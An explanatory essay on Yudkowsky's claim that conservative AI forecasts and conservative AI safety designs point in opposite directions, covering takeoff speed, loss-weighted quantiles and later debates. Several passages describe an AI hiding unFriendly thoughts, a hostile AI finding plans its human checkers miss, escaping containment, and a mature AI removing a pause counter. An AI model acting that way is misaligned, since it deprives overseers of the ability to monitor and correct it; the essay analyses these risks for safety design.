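# Yudkowsky on the two opposite meanings of "conservative" in AI forecasting and AI safety

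## What did Yudkowsky say about "conservative" assumptions, and where?

A conservative forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) leans towards little or slow change, but a conservative design for safe AI assumes fast change, because the design has to work even if the forecast is wrong.

The contrast comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was writing about Friendly AI, his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) therefore ruled out every safety method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He thought such a method might do very well in the short term but would then fail completely.

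Yudkowsky's contrast is mostly about takeoff, the rise of AI from about human level to far above it. A slow takeoff leaves people time to react, while a fast or hard takeoff leaves them little time to correct mistakes. The speed of takeoff is easy to confuse with timelines, which are estimates of when AI of a given level will arrive. A view on one does not determine a view on the other. For example, someone may expect no advanced AI before 2100 and still think that it will surpass its makers within a weekend once it arrives.

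### The toll bridge and the table of 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about the inner design of an AI's goals. In section 2.2, Yudkowsky compared Friendly AI with futurism, the practice of predicting future technology and its effects, and wrote that the conservative assumptions of the two are often "diametric opposites".

Yudkowsky's example is a toll bridge. To be careful, whoever forecasts the bridge's income should assume half as many drivers as expected, while whoever designs it should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The two can agree on how much traffic to expect and still plan for different amounts, because the forecaster is guarding against the bridge earning too little and the designer against it collapsing.

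For AI, Yudkowsky compared two machines. One runs a city's traffic and depends on people. The other works without people and commands strong nanotechnology, the power to build things to order from single atoms and molecules. Designers, he wrote, should be "biased towards assuming" the more powerful one. An AI that stays Friendly with nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly at the traffic lights, but perhaps not the other way round, just as a minivan can cross a bridge meant for tanks. (The step from tanks to software is open to dispute.)

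Yudkowsky also argued from the stakes, since a traffic AI could endanger a few million lives and an AI with nanotechnology could endanger billions. If lives at risk are simply multiplied by probability, a 0.1% chance of the more powerful AI should count for as much as certainty of the traffic AI, because a thousandth of six billion people, roughly the world's population in 2001, is six million. He disavowed the strict arithmetic but still held that planners should consider how much harm a scenario could do as well as how likely it is.

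He then listed six assumptions, each in a version for the forecaster and a version for the designer. In paraphrase:

| | Conservative forecast | Conservative design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI improves itself | Slowly, with human help or practice in the real world | Rapidly and by itself, perhaps with neither |
| What it needs before takeoff | Intelligence close to a person's | No general intelligence |
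| Length of takeoff | Months or years, to above human level | Weeks or hours, to superintelligence |
| Changes that Friendliness must survive | Minor ones | Drastic ones |
| Balance of power | The AI works inside the economy and needs people | The AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Room for mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no error beyond repair |

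If an AI can improve itself only with help, its programmers see each change and can object to it. But if it can rework its own way of thinking overnight, whatever keeps it Friendly has to work with nobody watching.

The assumption about what comes before takeoff affects how much warning people expect. A cautious forecaster assumes that takeoff can't start until an AI is about as intelligent as a person, which people would presumably notice. Yudkowsky asked designers to allow for a less intelligent program, perhaps one that couldn't hold a conversation, that still modifies itself and keeps growing more complex. In that case, a team that planned to add safety measures once the system seemed intelligent would be too late.

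The two columns differ on both how long takeoff lasts and how far it goes. In the forecaster's column, AI takes months or years to rise above the human level, while in the designer's it takes weeks or hours to rise far above it. A government could hold an inquiry during a takeoff that lasted a year, but would hardly have time to call a meeting during one that lasted an afternoon. The figures are rough, and in his glossary Yudkowsky describes a hard takeoff as lasting "days or hours".

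The designer has to prepare for large changes in how intelligent the AI is, how it sees the world, how its thinking works and what philosophy it holds. For a person, this would be closer to changing brains than changing jobs, and fewer people would bet on keeping their principles through that.

Whether an AI needs good intentions depends partly on the balance of power. An employee who dislikes the firm still turns up because he needs the wages. An AI that relies on people for electricity, parts and customers has a similar reason to cooperate, whatever its final goals. If it can make everything it needs itself, that reason disappears, and its designer cannot count on bargaining to keep it in line.

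Software companies commonly release a first version and then fix its faults. Yudkowsky says an AI designer must not plan on doing this. The designer can tolerate errors that can still be corrected, but not even one uncorrectable error in the first version to pass the human level.

A second table adds matters that have little to do with speed, such as faulty hardware, an AI that hides its thoughts, and programmers who got the philosophy wrong. Neither table contains a date, so a designer could accept every line of both and still believe that advanced AI is a century away.

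Yudkowsky expected a rapid takeoff as well as treating it as the worst case to design for. In the next section he wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario".

### The chain reaction and the three reasons of 2008

Seven years later, Yudkowsky returned to the speed of takeoff in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). This chapter usually gets the credit for the contrast.

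By now Yudkowsky had a fuller account of why takeoff might be fast. It rests on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that becomes more intelligent also becomes better at writing AI, rewrites itself, and starts the next round from a higher level. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics pointed out that AI had a reputation for very slow progress. Yudkowsky answered them with a historical example he called "loosely analogous".

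In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a pile. They cared about *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction sustains itself if *k* is at least 1 and fades otherwise. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December 1942 his team drew out the last control rod in small steps, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would not level off.

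The pile had reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A neutron lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes held 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. This pace was manageable only because a few neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, appear about ten seconds late and raise the average. Without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

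Yudkowsky took this as a warning not to confuse AI timelines with takeoff speed. The physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it ran, events moved at the speed of nuclear reactions. Similarly, decades of slow AI research don't imply that a finished AI will also improve slowly.

He also compared the threshold to one in AI self-improvement. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement sets off a chain of about 1,667 in all (the sum of 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² and so on) before the chain dies out, but if the average is 1.0006, the sum has no limit. The two averages differ by little more than a tenth of one percent. The physicists crossed their threshold by adding uranium slowly and steadily, and steady work on AI could likewise lead to an abrupt leap.

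This answers the objection that slow research rules out a fast takeoff. It gives no reason to think the figure for AI is above 1, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of it. A figure above 1 would not determine the pace either, since that depends on how long each round takes. A round took a tenth of a second for Fermi's neutrons, but it could take months for an AI that has to wait for new chips or the results of long experiments.

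Yudkowsky gave other reasons for thinking a leap likely in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, right after the story of the pile. Natural selection had acted on our ancestors' brains at a roughly steady rate for millions of years, yet their abilities rose sharply a few tens of thousands of years ago. A promising prototype might also attract enough money to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would produce a thousand times the intelligence, but did not want to rely on that doubt. Finally, people may misjudge the scale of intelligence. Everything below a dull human looks simply dumb to us, so an AI might seem to make no progress for most of its climb and then go from village idiot to Einstein in about a month, though he did not find the details of this last scenario plausible.

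This part of the chapter closes with the passage about caution, where Yudkowsky wrote that he tended to assume "arbitrarily large potential jumps for intelligence". He gave three reasons: this is the conservative assumption, it discourages proposals to build AI without really understanding it, and large jumps seemed probable to him in the real world.

These reasons are independent, so a reader who rejects the claim that jumps are probable, the only forecast among them, can still accept the others. The appeal to caution requires only that a large jump be possible. The remark about discouraging proposals is about how the assumption affects the people who make it. A team that expects plenty of time can plan to find its mistakes as they turn up, instead of understanding the system beforehand as it would have to if it expected no time.

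Yudkowsky also considered the reverse case. If he found a field where it was safer to assume slow improvement, he would demand that a plan also survive an AI that "lingers at a near-human stage for years or longer". On this view, being cautious means planning for whichever speed of improvement would make the plan fail. He added that he was not willing to offer narrow confidence intervals in this area.

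"I tend to assume" is mild wording that describes a habit, and his 2001 phrase, "biased towards assuming", is hardly stronger. Yudkowsky did not write in either passage that a designer *must* assume the largest jump. He was stricter about what the mere possibility of a jump requires. A safety technique "cannot assume" that programmers will be able to monitor the AI against its will, rewrite it or threaten it with military force, and the programmers "should assume" that the AI has complete access to its own source code.

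His forecast had not softened since 2001. Later in the chapter he gave sharp jumps "the dominant probability". His own work therefore fits the toll bridge example poorly, because the accountant and the engineer use different numbers, while Yudkowsky used much the same one for forecasting and for safety planning. To judge the argument from caution, readers have to set aside his belief that a fast takeoff was coming anyway.

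### Which text to credit

Yudkowsky drew the contrast explicitly in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which contains the toll bridge, the phrase "diametric opposites" and the two-column table. None of these appears in the 2008 chapter. There he used "conservative" only in the designer's sense, for the assumption that a safe plan should start from, and did not mention that a forecaster would use the same word for the opposite. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a 2023 essay about machine learning researchers, quotes the toll bridge passage and correctly dates it to 2001.

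The mix-up is easy to understand, because the 2008 chapter also uses two bridge examples, though neither concerns toll revenue. In one, Yudkowsky observed that an engineer need not know the exact weight a bridge will bear, as long as she can show that it bears at least 30 tons. In the other, he compared an AI designed for extreme conditions to a bridge built for trucks, which will also carry a car.

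Yudkowsky (2007) put a draft of the chapter on his website, with the three reasons at the end of section 7. They appear in the same words at the end of section 15.8 of the printed book, on pages 327 and 328.

The older document may have lost readers for a different reason. In a forum thread titled *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one commenter called it obsolete and largely replaced by "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's later proposal that an AI should act on an extrapolation of what people want rather than on their literal wishes. That criticism concerns how to design an AI's goals, which doesn't affect the toll bridge example.

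## Why can the same uncertainty lead to two opposite cautious assumptions?

Being cautious about an uncertain number means guarding against whichever mistake would be worse. For a forecaster, that mistake is predicting upheaval and looking foolish when the decade turns out to be ordinary. A designer has the opposite concern, because a design that relies on an ordinary decade fails if there is upheaval.

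### How lopsided costs move the best guess

Suppose a guess does *l* units of harm for every unit it is too low, and *h* units of harm for every unit it is too high. The guess that does the least harm on average is then the *l*/(*l* + *h*) quantile of the guesser's beliefs. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a probability distribution lies, so the truth has a 10% chance of being below the 10% quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces the rule to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

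Raising the guess by one unit reduces the loss by *l* if the truth lies above the guess and increases it by *h* if the truth lies below. Raising it therefore lowers the expected loss as long as *l* times the probability that the truth is higher exceeds *h* times the probability that it is lower. The expected loss is smallest when the probability that the truth lies below the guess is *l*/(*l* + *h*). If both errors are equally bad, that probability is one half and the best guess is the median.

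Penalties proportional to the error belong to a wider class that makes a quantile the best guess, which Gneiting (2011) describes in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*. The class also includes penalties proportional to the error on a logarithmic scale. Penalties that grow with the square of the error make the mean the best guess instead.

In his earlier paper, Gneiting simulated three people forecasting a volatile asset price. One knew the process behind the price and always predicted its true average, while an optimist always predicted 5 and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly had the smallest average absolute error, and the optimist had the smallest error as a proportion of the forecast. The informed forecaster did best only on squared error. Calling a forecast good or cautious means little until someone has specified how bad each kind of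 error is.

### The toll bridge in numbers

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for his toll bridge, so the figures here are invented. The planner who forecasts revenue and the engineer who designs the bridge agree on a lognormal distribution for daily traffic, with a median of 10,000 vehicles and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Traffic is then as likely to be at least double the median as it is to be half or less, and it has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 6,100 and 16,500 vehicles a day.

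The planner borrows against the tolls, and an overestimate costs her nine times as much per vehicle as an underestimate. Her best figure is the 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, quantile, which is about 5,300. Lowering her figure by one vehicle from 10,000 would save her 9 half the time and cost her 1 the other half, an average gain of 4. At 5,300 the expected saving and the expected cost are both 0.9, so she gains nothing by going lower.

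For the engineer, each vehicle he fails to allow for is 999 times as bad as each one he allows for needlessly, so he picks the 99.9% quantile, about 47,000. He doesn't expect 47,000 vehicles, just as she doesn't expect 5,300.

Operators of electricity grids face a similar choice when they decide how much reserve power to hold alongside renewable sources. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers a user who pays for protection by the unit. The best level of protection depends on the ratio of the cost of a unit of protection to the cost of a unit of unprotected loss. If protection costs 1 and the loss costs 1,000, the user should protect up to the 99.9% quantile, as the engineer does.

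Yudkowsky's own multiples were half the expected traffic for revenue and ten times for engineering. On the invented beliefs, traffic has about an 8% chance of being less than half the median, so halving suits a planner for whom overestimates cost about eleven times as much. Ten times the median is roughly a two-in-a-million event. To justify designing for it, an underestimate would have to cost about half a million times as much as an overestimate. The multiple looks less extreme if the two people are less sure about the traffic:

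| Log standard deviation | Planner's figure (10% quantile) | Engineer's figure (99.9% quantile) | Chance of more than 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7,300 | 22,000 | Practically nil |
| 0.5 | 5,300 | 47,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 | 2,800 | 220,000 | About 1% |

The costs are the same in every row, so the planner's and the engineer's figures move apart only because they know less about the traffic. If they knew the traffic exactly, they would both write down 10,000.

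Either of them can go wrong by using the other's number. Suppose the engineer mistakes the planner's 5,300 for a central estimate and multiplies it by 4.7, the safety factor he used to get from 10,000 to 47,000. He will build for about 25,000 vehicles, and the chance of more traffic than that is over 3% instead of 0.1%. He may have no way of noticing the mistake. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for their "best prediction" are rarely told what "best" means. Some report a mean, some a median, and some a quantile that reflects whether overestimating or underestimating is worse for them.

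### The same calculation for takeoff

The cautious directions are reversed for the length of takeoff, because a higher number means a less dramatic outcome. In another invented example, a forecaster and a designer share a median of 24 months and a log standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 9 and 65 months.

The forecaster would be more embarrassed to predict a takeoff that is too short than one that is too long. If the embarrassment is nine times as great per month, she picks the 90% quantile and says 86 months. The designer is afraid of counting on time that he won't have. If wrongly counting on a month is 99 times as bad as needlessly doing without one, he picks the 1% quantile and plans for 2.3 months. Someone who read only the two figures, about seven years and about ten weeks, would conclude that they disagree deeply about AI, even though their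 uncertainty is the same.

Even 2.3 months is longer than the "weeks or hours" in Yudkowsky's 2001 table. Under these beliefs, a takeoff of under one month has a probability of about 1 in 1,350, so planning for it makes sense only if assuming too slow a takeoff is about 1,350 times as bad as assuming too fast a one. A designer could also reach the table's figures by being less certain, or by expecting a fast takeoff in the first place, as Yudkowsky did.

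The engineer has the advantage of traffic records, and he can also set a limit on the load by calculating the weight of lorries packed end to end across the bridge. Nobody has records of past AI takeoffs, and the 1% quantile depends on the tail of the distribution, where a guess about the distribution's shape makes the most difference.

### What a forecaster has to lose

Rob Bensinger repeated Yudkowsky's contrast in the 2023 essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*. A reader asked in the comments for an explanation with numbers, and another commenter gave one that compares two people who both see a 10% chance that runaway AI will destroy everything of value.

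One of them has no influence and only a reputation to protect. If this person sounds the alarm, the attention adds 5 and looking crazy subtracts 5, so the two cancel out. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe comes and the warning looks wrong, which subtracts another 5, or 4.5 on average. In the other 10% of cases, having predicted the catastrophe would be worth 100, but the commenter cut this to 1 because everyone would soon be dead. That adds 0.1 on average, for a total of -4.4.

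Staying calm earns 1 point for looking sensible if nothing happens, which adds 0.9 on average. Missing the catastrophe would lose 200 points, but the commenter cut this to 1 for the same reason, so it subtracts 0.1 on average. The total is +0.8, so the forecaster stays calm.

The result depends entirely on those two cuts. If people survived to give praise and blame, warning would score +5.5 and staying calm would score -19.1. So the calculation explains why someone might play down extinction, but not why the same person would play down a disaster whose survivors could criticize them.

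The other person's words do affect what happens. The commenter supposed that a warning raises the chance of a serious response from 2% to 2.5%, and that such a response gives a 20% chance of survival in the 10% of cases where catastrophe would otherwise come. Multiplying the 0.5-point increase by 20% and 10% gives an extra 0.01% chance that humanity survives. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, which matters far more than a few points of reputation.

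The commenter mentioned that a warning could also backfire, by making people ignore later warnings or by drawing resources away from other dangers, but thought these effects were probably minor. That assumption is the argument's weak point, because the whole benefit depends on a gain of half a percentage point that nobody could measure. If a premature warning made people half a point *less* likely to respond, then by the same multiplication this person should keep quiet.

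The fear of looking foolish, at least, is real. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* discusses an experiment in which smoke comes from under a door. Students who were alone in the room responded 75% of the time. Yudkowsky attributed the hesitation of students in groups to a fear of looking foolish in front of others, rather than a fear of wasting effort.

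The reader who had asked for numbers still objected that treating a 10% risk as a 10% risk isn't caution at all. That is a fair point about the word "caution", and it also applies to the planner and the engineer. Neither of them adjusts any probability, and their figures are cautious only because they account for the consequences of being wrong.

### How far the stakes can outweigh a small probability

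The physicist Leo Szilard recalled a conversation from before Fermi built his reactor. Fermi had called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi didn't dispute the number, but he replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it, and that he would get excited about a ten per cent chance of dying from pneumonia.

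Yudkowsky used a much lower probability, 0.1%, in his 2001 argument from stakes. He had good reason to disavow the strict arithmetic, because multiplying probability by stakes has no natural stopping point. A one-in-a-million chance of losing six trillion future lives would weigh just as much, and whoever imagined the largest disaster could claim all the attention. The comparison also leaves out the cost of preparing and whether preparing would help. The engineer stops at 47,000 vehicles because his rule includes the cost of protection.

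In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky said that he was usually fine with dropping a one-off probability of 0.1% from his calculations, but that 10% was much too high to drop from a major strategic calculation. So the argument from stakes is much stronger for someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance than for someone who gives it 0.1%.

Yudkowsky also thought Fermi's ten per cent estimate was too low. He argued that nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely. He suspected Fermi of putting on a show of solemn doubt, but admitted that this suspicion might be unkind.

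### Three habits called conservative forecasting

If Yudkowsky was right about Fermi, Fermi's mistake was in his probability estimate, before any weighing of consequences. People call at least three ways of making a forecast "conservative", and only two of them can make it more accurate.

Careful reasoning is the most respectable sense of "conservative". A careful forecaster checks her evidence, claims no more than it supports and admits how much she doesn't know. Her forecast can still include extreme outcomes. If she has little evidence about how long takeoff will last, she should spread her probability widely, over very short takeoffs as well as very long ones.

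Another habit is to discount dramatic predictions. Futurists have often promised too much, so a forecaster may scale down their predictions or her own first guesses. This improves accuracy if the exaggeration is real and she has its size about right, but recent forecasts of AI progress show how it can go wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) predicted too little progress. The superforecasters had the largest errors and were still too low in the second year, when the machine learning researchers had improved.

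A 2022 tournament produced a similar result. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that language models beat expectations on three well-known tests, and that superforecasters in particular had underestimated AI progress. Adjusting their forecasts further towards modesty would have made them less accurate.

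Forecasts don't always err in that direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These questions covered a few years at most, so the results are weak evidence about the speed of takeoff, but they do show that a forecaster needs to measure the error before correcting for it.

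The remaining habit is to assume without argument that things will stay normal. Bensinger refused to call this conservative, because it "conflates 'sounds normal' with 'robust to uncertainty'". One person who replied to the essay defended something close to it, called conservative epistemology, which distrusts abstract arguments that lack direct evidence. This person suggested that many machine learning researchers have no real probability of extinction in mind, even if they write one down in a survey, because this distrust keeps them from taking the idea seriously.

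That may well be a fair description of them, but distrusting an argument for a fast takeoff is not evidence for a slow one. The reply's example was masks early in the COVID pandemic, when many people, including epidemiologists, said there was no evidence masks worked and didn't suggest wearing them anyway. Masks are cheap, so a modest chance that they helped was reason enough to wear one.

If a forecaster assumes the future will be normal, the designer cannot correct the error by planning cautiously. Suppose the forecaster's honest distribution for takeoff is the one above, with a log standard deviation of 1, but he dismisses the extremes as outlandish and reports 0.5. The designer again plans for the 1% quantile, which is now 7.5 months instead of 2.3. The designer thinks the chance of running out of time is 1%, but it is actually about 12%.

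## Is it always safer to design for a fast takeoff?

Designing for a fast takeoff is safer only if the design also works in a slow one and people can finish it in time. The first condition looks easy to meet in Yudkowsky's analogy, where any bridge that holds a tank will also hold a minivan. In 2008 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to strategy. He planned for a world where the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence decides the outcome for everyone, and so has to be Friendly. If no sharp jump came, he argued, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the technical work for the harder case "should leave us better off, not worse".

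Designing for a fast takeoff means that safety must not depend on the AI being weak, so designers can't rely on an off switch or on a reward button that the AI could seize. Yudkowsky did not object to such extra precautions, but he thought none of them was safe unless the AI had no wish to hurt anyone. He suggested testing a design by imagining that the AI has magic. If the AI would then hurt people, the design is wrong, even if the AI never becomes that powerful.

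But a slow takeoff may bring problems that a fast one doesn't, whereas a tank and a minivan differ only in how heavily they load a bridge.

### Dangers of a slow takeoff

If AI stays near the human level for ten years, thousands of companies, governments and criminals could be running their own systems. A design that keeps one AI Friendly does nothing about the others. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he wrote that a plan must survive years of near-human AI wherever slow improvement is the harder case.

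His second table of 2001 also covers dangers other than speed. In paraphrase:

| Easier assumption | Conservative design assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software are reliable | Hardware makes errors and software has bugs |
| The AI runs on ordinary, orderly computers | It runs on irregular hardware or untrusted machines across the internet |
| People can observe its thinking and confirm that it is Friendly | It could probably hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried |
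| It lacks the skill to rewrite its goals completely | It understands its goals and can change them at will |
| There is one AI | There are many, with different goals, and they may evolve |
| Serious harm would take a majority of the AIs | One AI among millions can do severe damage |
| The programmers have fully understood the problem | They have made basic philosophical errors |

The row about the number of AIs conflicts with assuming a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single AI racing ahead of everyone, but in this row a single AI is the easier assumption. A slower takeoff gives rivals time to build their own. If each AI independently has a 99% chance of being safe, there is only a 37% chance that a hundred of them are all safe. So the fastest takeoff is the worst case for reaction time, but probably not for the number of AIs that could go wrong.

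A policy built for the extreme case can also do harm in the mild one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse". Their main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. This would concentrate the market in a few companies. If many products then relied on the same model, a single flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They concede that the opposite policy, encouraging open models, could release a superintelligence that nobody controls, and they doubt that a compromise would work.

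This objection is strong against some policies but weak against Yudkowsky's design standard. If change is slow, a licensing law might do damage, but an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone does none. Yudkowsky also wasn't asking for such laws in 2008, when he called restrictions on supercomputers "a proposal of dubious benefit".

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Yudkowsky gives nearly the same rule in his 2008 chapter, that a strategy should not leave people worse off if the sharp jump never comes. Early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection pass this test easily. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend open model releases for now, even though these don't pass the test, provided that governments stay ready to change course. Governments could stop future releases but couldn't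 recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary regulation. They answer that restrictions gain a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind the best closed ones. For a longer delay, governments would need more and more control over what people may build and publish. They point out that the US government once restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They would rather pay to secure hospitals, schools and power grids, though they don't expect a smooth transition.

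Better security would help against criminals who use AI, and perhaps against a moderately capable AI acting on its own. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the forecast behind this advice. It expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years, and then to be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't. If a policy would help in one of these futures and hurt in the other, people have to judge how likely each future is, because caution alone can't settle the choice.

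### Can designers meet the standard in time?

Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that engineers can always choose assumptions so harsh that the "problem becomes impossible". One of his own assumptions comes close to doing this. In his first table, he asks designers to allow for a takeoff that begins in a program without general intelligence. But he doubted that training a sufficiently stupid program could have any lasting effect on the superhuman mind that grew out of it. He also thought that letting a population of AIs evolve would make Friendliness much harder.

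In 2008 Yudkowsky left out of his planning the very worst case, in which any one bad AI can destroy humanity whatever the good ones do, so every AI ever built has to be safe. He wrote that "we are doomed" if the world is like that, and planned instead for a difficult case that people might still win.

He also advised designers not to give up on a wide margin too soon, since it may be easier to achieve than they expect. For example, he wanted Friendliness to survive radiation that flips bits in the computer's memory. He didn't think this would be very hard once the AI could write its own code, and a goal system too fragile for a few flipped bits would probably not survive an AI redesigning its own mind.

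Even a solvable problem may take too long to solve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that AGI will exist by 2030. Some research might give stronger theoretical guarantees than current methods, but they say it is unclear whether that research would be ready in time. They therefore concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to the systems they already build.

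The safer choice can depend on how likely each design is to be ready in time. In an invented example, one design works at any takeoff speed but has only a 30% chance of being ready, while a simpler one has a 95% chance of being ready but fails in a fast takeoff. If deployment can't be delayed and an unfinished design is useless, the simpler design is better unless the chance of a fast takeoff is above 68%. If the first design had a 90% chance of being ready, it would be better whenever the chance of a fast takeoff was above about 5%.

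The example assumes that a team must choose one design, but the team could start with the simpler one and keep working on the other if it has enough people for both. The example also assumes that the AI arrives on schedule. If builders could agree to wait, they would have much less reason to settle for the simpler design.

### What the preparation costs

Some preparation for a fast takeoff takes little effort. In section 5.8 of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked teams to have safeguards in place before a hard takeoff was even remotely possible. He wanted the AI to already know where to look for guidance if one began, and to take no drastic action until things settled down. His cautionary example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. When Lenat switched it on, Yudkowsky wrote, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff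 happened to be impossible. By contrast, scientists on the Manhattan Project took seriously a tiny chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and three physicists wrote a paper to rule it out.

Yudkowsky proposed an "improvements counter" for any program that improves itself. Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. Once it has made 50,000 that no programmer has approved, it stops improving itself and calls the team. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its work and shuts down. The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

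Nearly all the alarms would be false, but Yudkowsky thought the counter would still be useful. A team that leaves a program running overnight doesn't want to find it changed beyond recognition in the morning, whether or not it has become superintelligent. In this example, preparing for the extreme case also helps in the ordinary one, as he claimed.

Yudkowsky called the counter "makeshift", and it has obvious gaps. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, or one that finished within the first 50,000 improvements. A more mature AI might also remove the counter as a bug unless it understood and accepted the reason for pausing, so the counter is a safeguard that works only while the AI is weak.

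A full theory of safe AI would take years of work by people who could be doing something else. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggests estimating where effort does the most good by assuming that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The chance is low when progress falls far short of what the problem requires and high when progress far exceeds it. A little extra progress then raises the chance of success most when that chance is 50%. The gain is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure, so it is about 25 times as large at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

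It isn't always best to prepare for the worst. Someone who thinks disaster is fairly unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than expected, because the others will probably be fine anyway. But someone who thinks disaster is likely should work on scenarios that are better than expected, where there is more hope of changing the result. A designer who thinks a fast takeoff would almost certainly be fatal therefore has a reason to prepare for a slower one.

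### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris thinks that AI safety researchers often confuse several reasons for making worst-case assumptions. The strongest reason applies when an opponent is looking for weaknesses. If ten clever people check the plans of an AI that is trying to do harm, the AI will probably find a plan whose danger they all miss. The AI isn't choosing at random, so the fact that most possible plans are harmless doesn't protect them.

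A training procedure, unlike a hostile AI, isn't working against people. It may produce a dangerous AI because most of the AIs it could find are dangerous, but if half of them were safe, people would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Takeoff speed is similar, because nothing picks the speed in order to hurt people. A hostile AI can be assumed to find any hole in its containment because it is looking for one, but that is no reason to assume that it will become superintelligent in an afternoon. Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky about hostile AIs but thinks a hard takeoff is less likely than Yudkowsky does.

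Another reason for assuming the worst is to find a solution that works everywhere. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that usually nobody is listening, because a code that is safe from this eavesdropper is also safe from weaker ones. This is the tank bridge argument again. Shlegeris adds that the harsh assumptions must not make the problem impossible, a condition Yudkowsky would recognize.

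Many unlikely dangers can also add up. Shlegeris mentions a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't find this likely, but he can imagine a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance (the figure is invented), the chance of at least one happening would be 63%.

The researcher Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris thanks for her suggestions, reduces the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the cases where they do. A designer can prepare for a fast takeoff without expecting one. Calling a fast takeoff far-fetched is therefore not an objection to preparing for it, unless the preparation takes too many resources or can't succeed.

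### What is the heaviest load?

A commenter on Bensinger's 2023 essay objected to the bridge comparison. Bridge engineers have traffic records and can work out the heaviest possible load. But the commenter wrote that if you asked ten people what AI developers are building, you would get ten different answers. Nobody knows the design of the finished system or the most it could do.

Yudkowsky's test, which imagines that an AI has magic and so unlimited power, is a partial answer. If the designers can build an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, they don't need to know how much harm it could do. But they can't actually give an AI unlimited power, so they can never run the test. Even cryptographers limit the computing power of their imaginary eavesdropper, since unlimited computing power would break public-key encryption.

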